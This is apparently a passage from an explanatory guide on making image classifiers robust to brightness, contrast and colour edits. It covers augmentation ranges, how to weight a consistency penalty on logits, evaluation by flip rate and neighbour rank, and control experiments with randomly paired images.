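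| Finding edited copies of a picture | the edits that users are likely to make | worth trying, on representations of fixed length | neighbour rank |
| Resisting attacks | attacked pictures as well as photometric edits | small benefit at best | strong attacks and severe contrast changes |

The range of each edit should cover the conditions the model will meet but stay within the limits human viewers have confirmed. Ordinary photographs seldom need ranges as wide as those that protected the robot from a spotlight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even mild colour jitter harmed some classes, so a developer can start with about 10 per cent for brightness and contrast and widen the range only if tests at stronger settings still show many changed labels. Brightness should vary in both directions, because training only on brighter copies may not help with darker ones.

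It makes sense to train on edited copies without a penalty first, since this is simpler and produced most of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If edited copies still rank behind many other photographs, the developer can add a penalty with a small weight and raise the weight gradually until accuracy on unedited pictures starts to fall. The weight of 1.0 is no guide for other networks, because the size of DS depends on the number of classes and the scale of the logits. Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they applied their penalties to the probabilities or the penultimate features instead of the logits.

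After training, the tester should measure flip rate, neighbour rank and distance relative to the same-class average again, including at settings between and beyond those used in training and with kinds of edit not used in training. Converting the test pictures to grey shows whether the model still uses colour. If accuracy hardly changes, the model may be making little use of colour, which is harmless when it classifies vehicles but a serious warning when it sorts fruit. The tester should also include pictures that only colour can distinguish, such as the two balls, because a model that ignores colour can pass every other test.

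Showing that a penalty caused the improvement requires four networks with the same design and length of training. The first trains on unedited photographs, the second on edited copies, and the third on edited copies with the penalty. The fourth also trains on edited copies, but its penalty pairs each photograph with the copy of a different, randomly chosen photograph. If DS falls as much with random pairs as with true pairs, the penalty has probably just made the logits smaller. Each network needs several training runs with different random starting weights, because a difference of a point or less can easily arise by chance.
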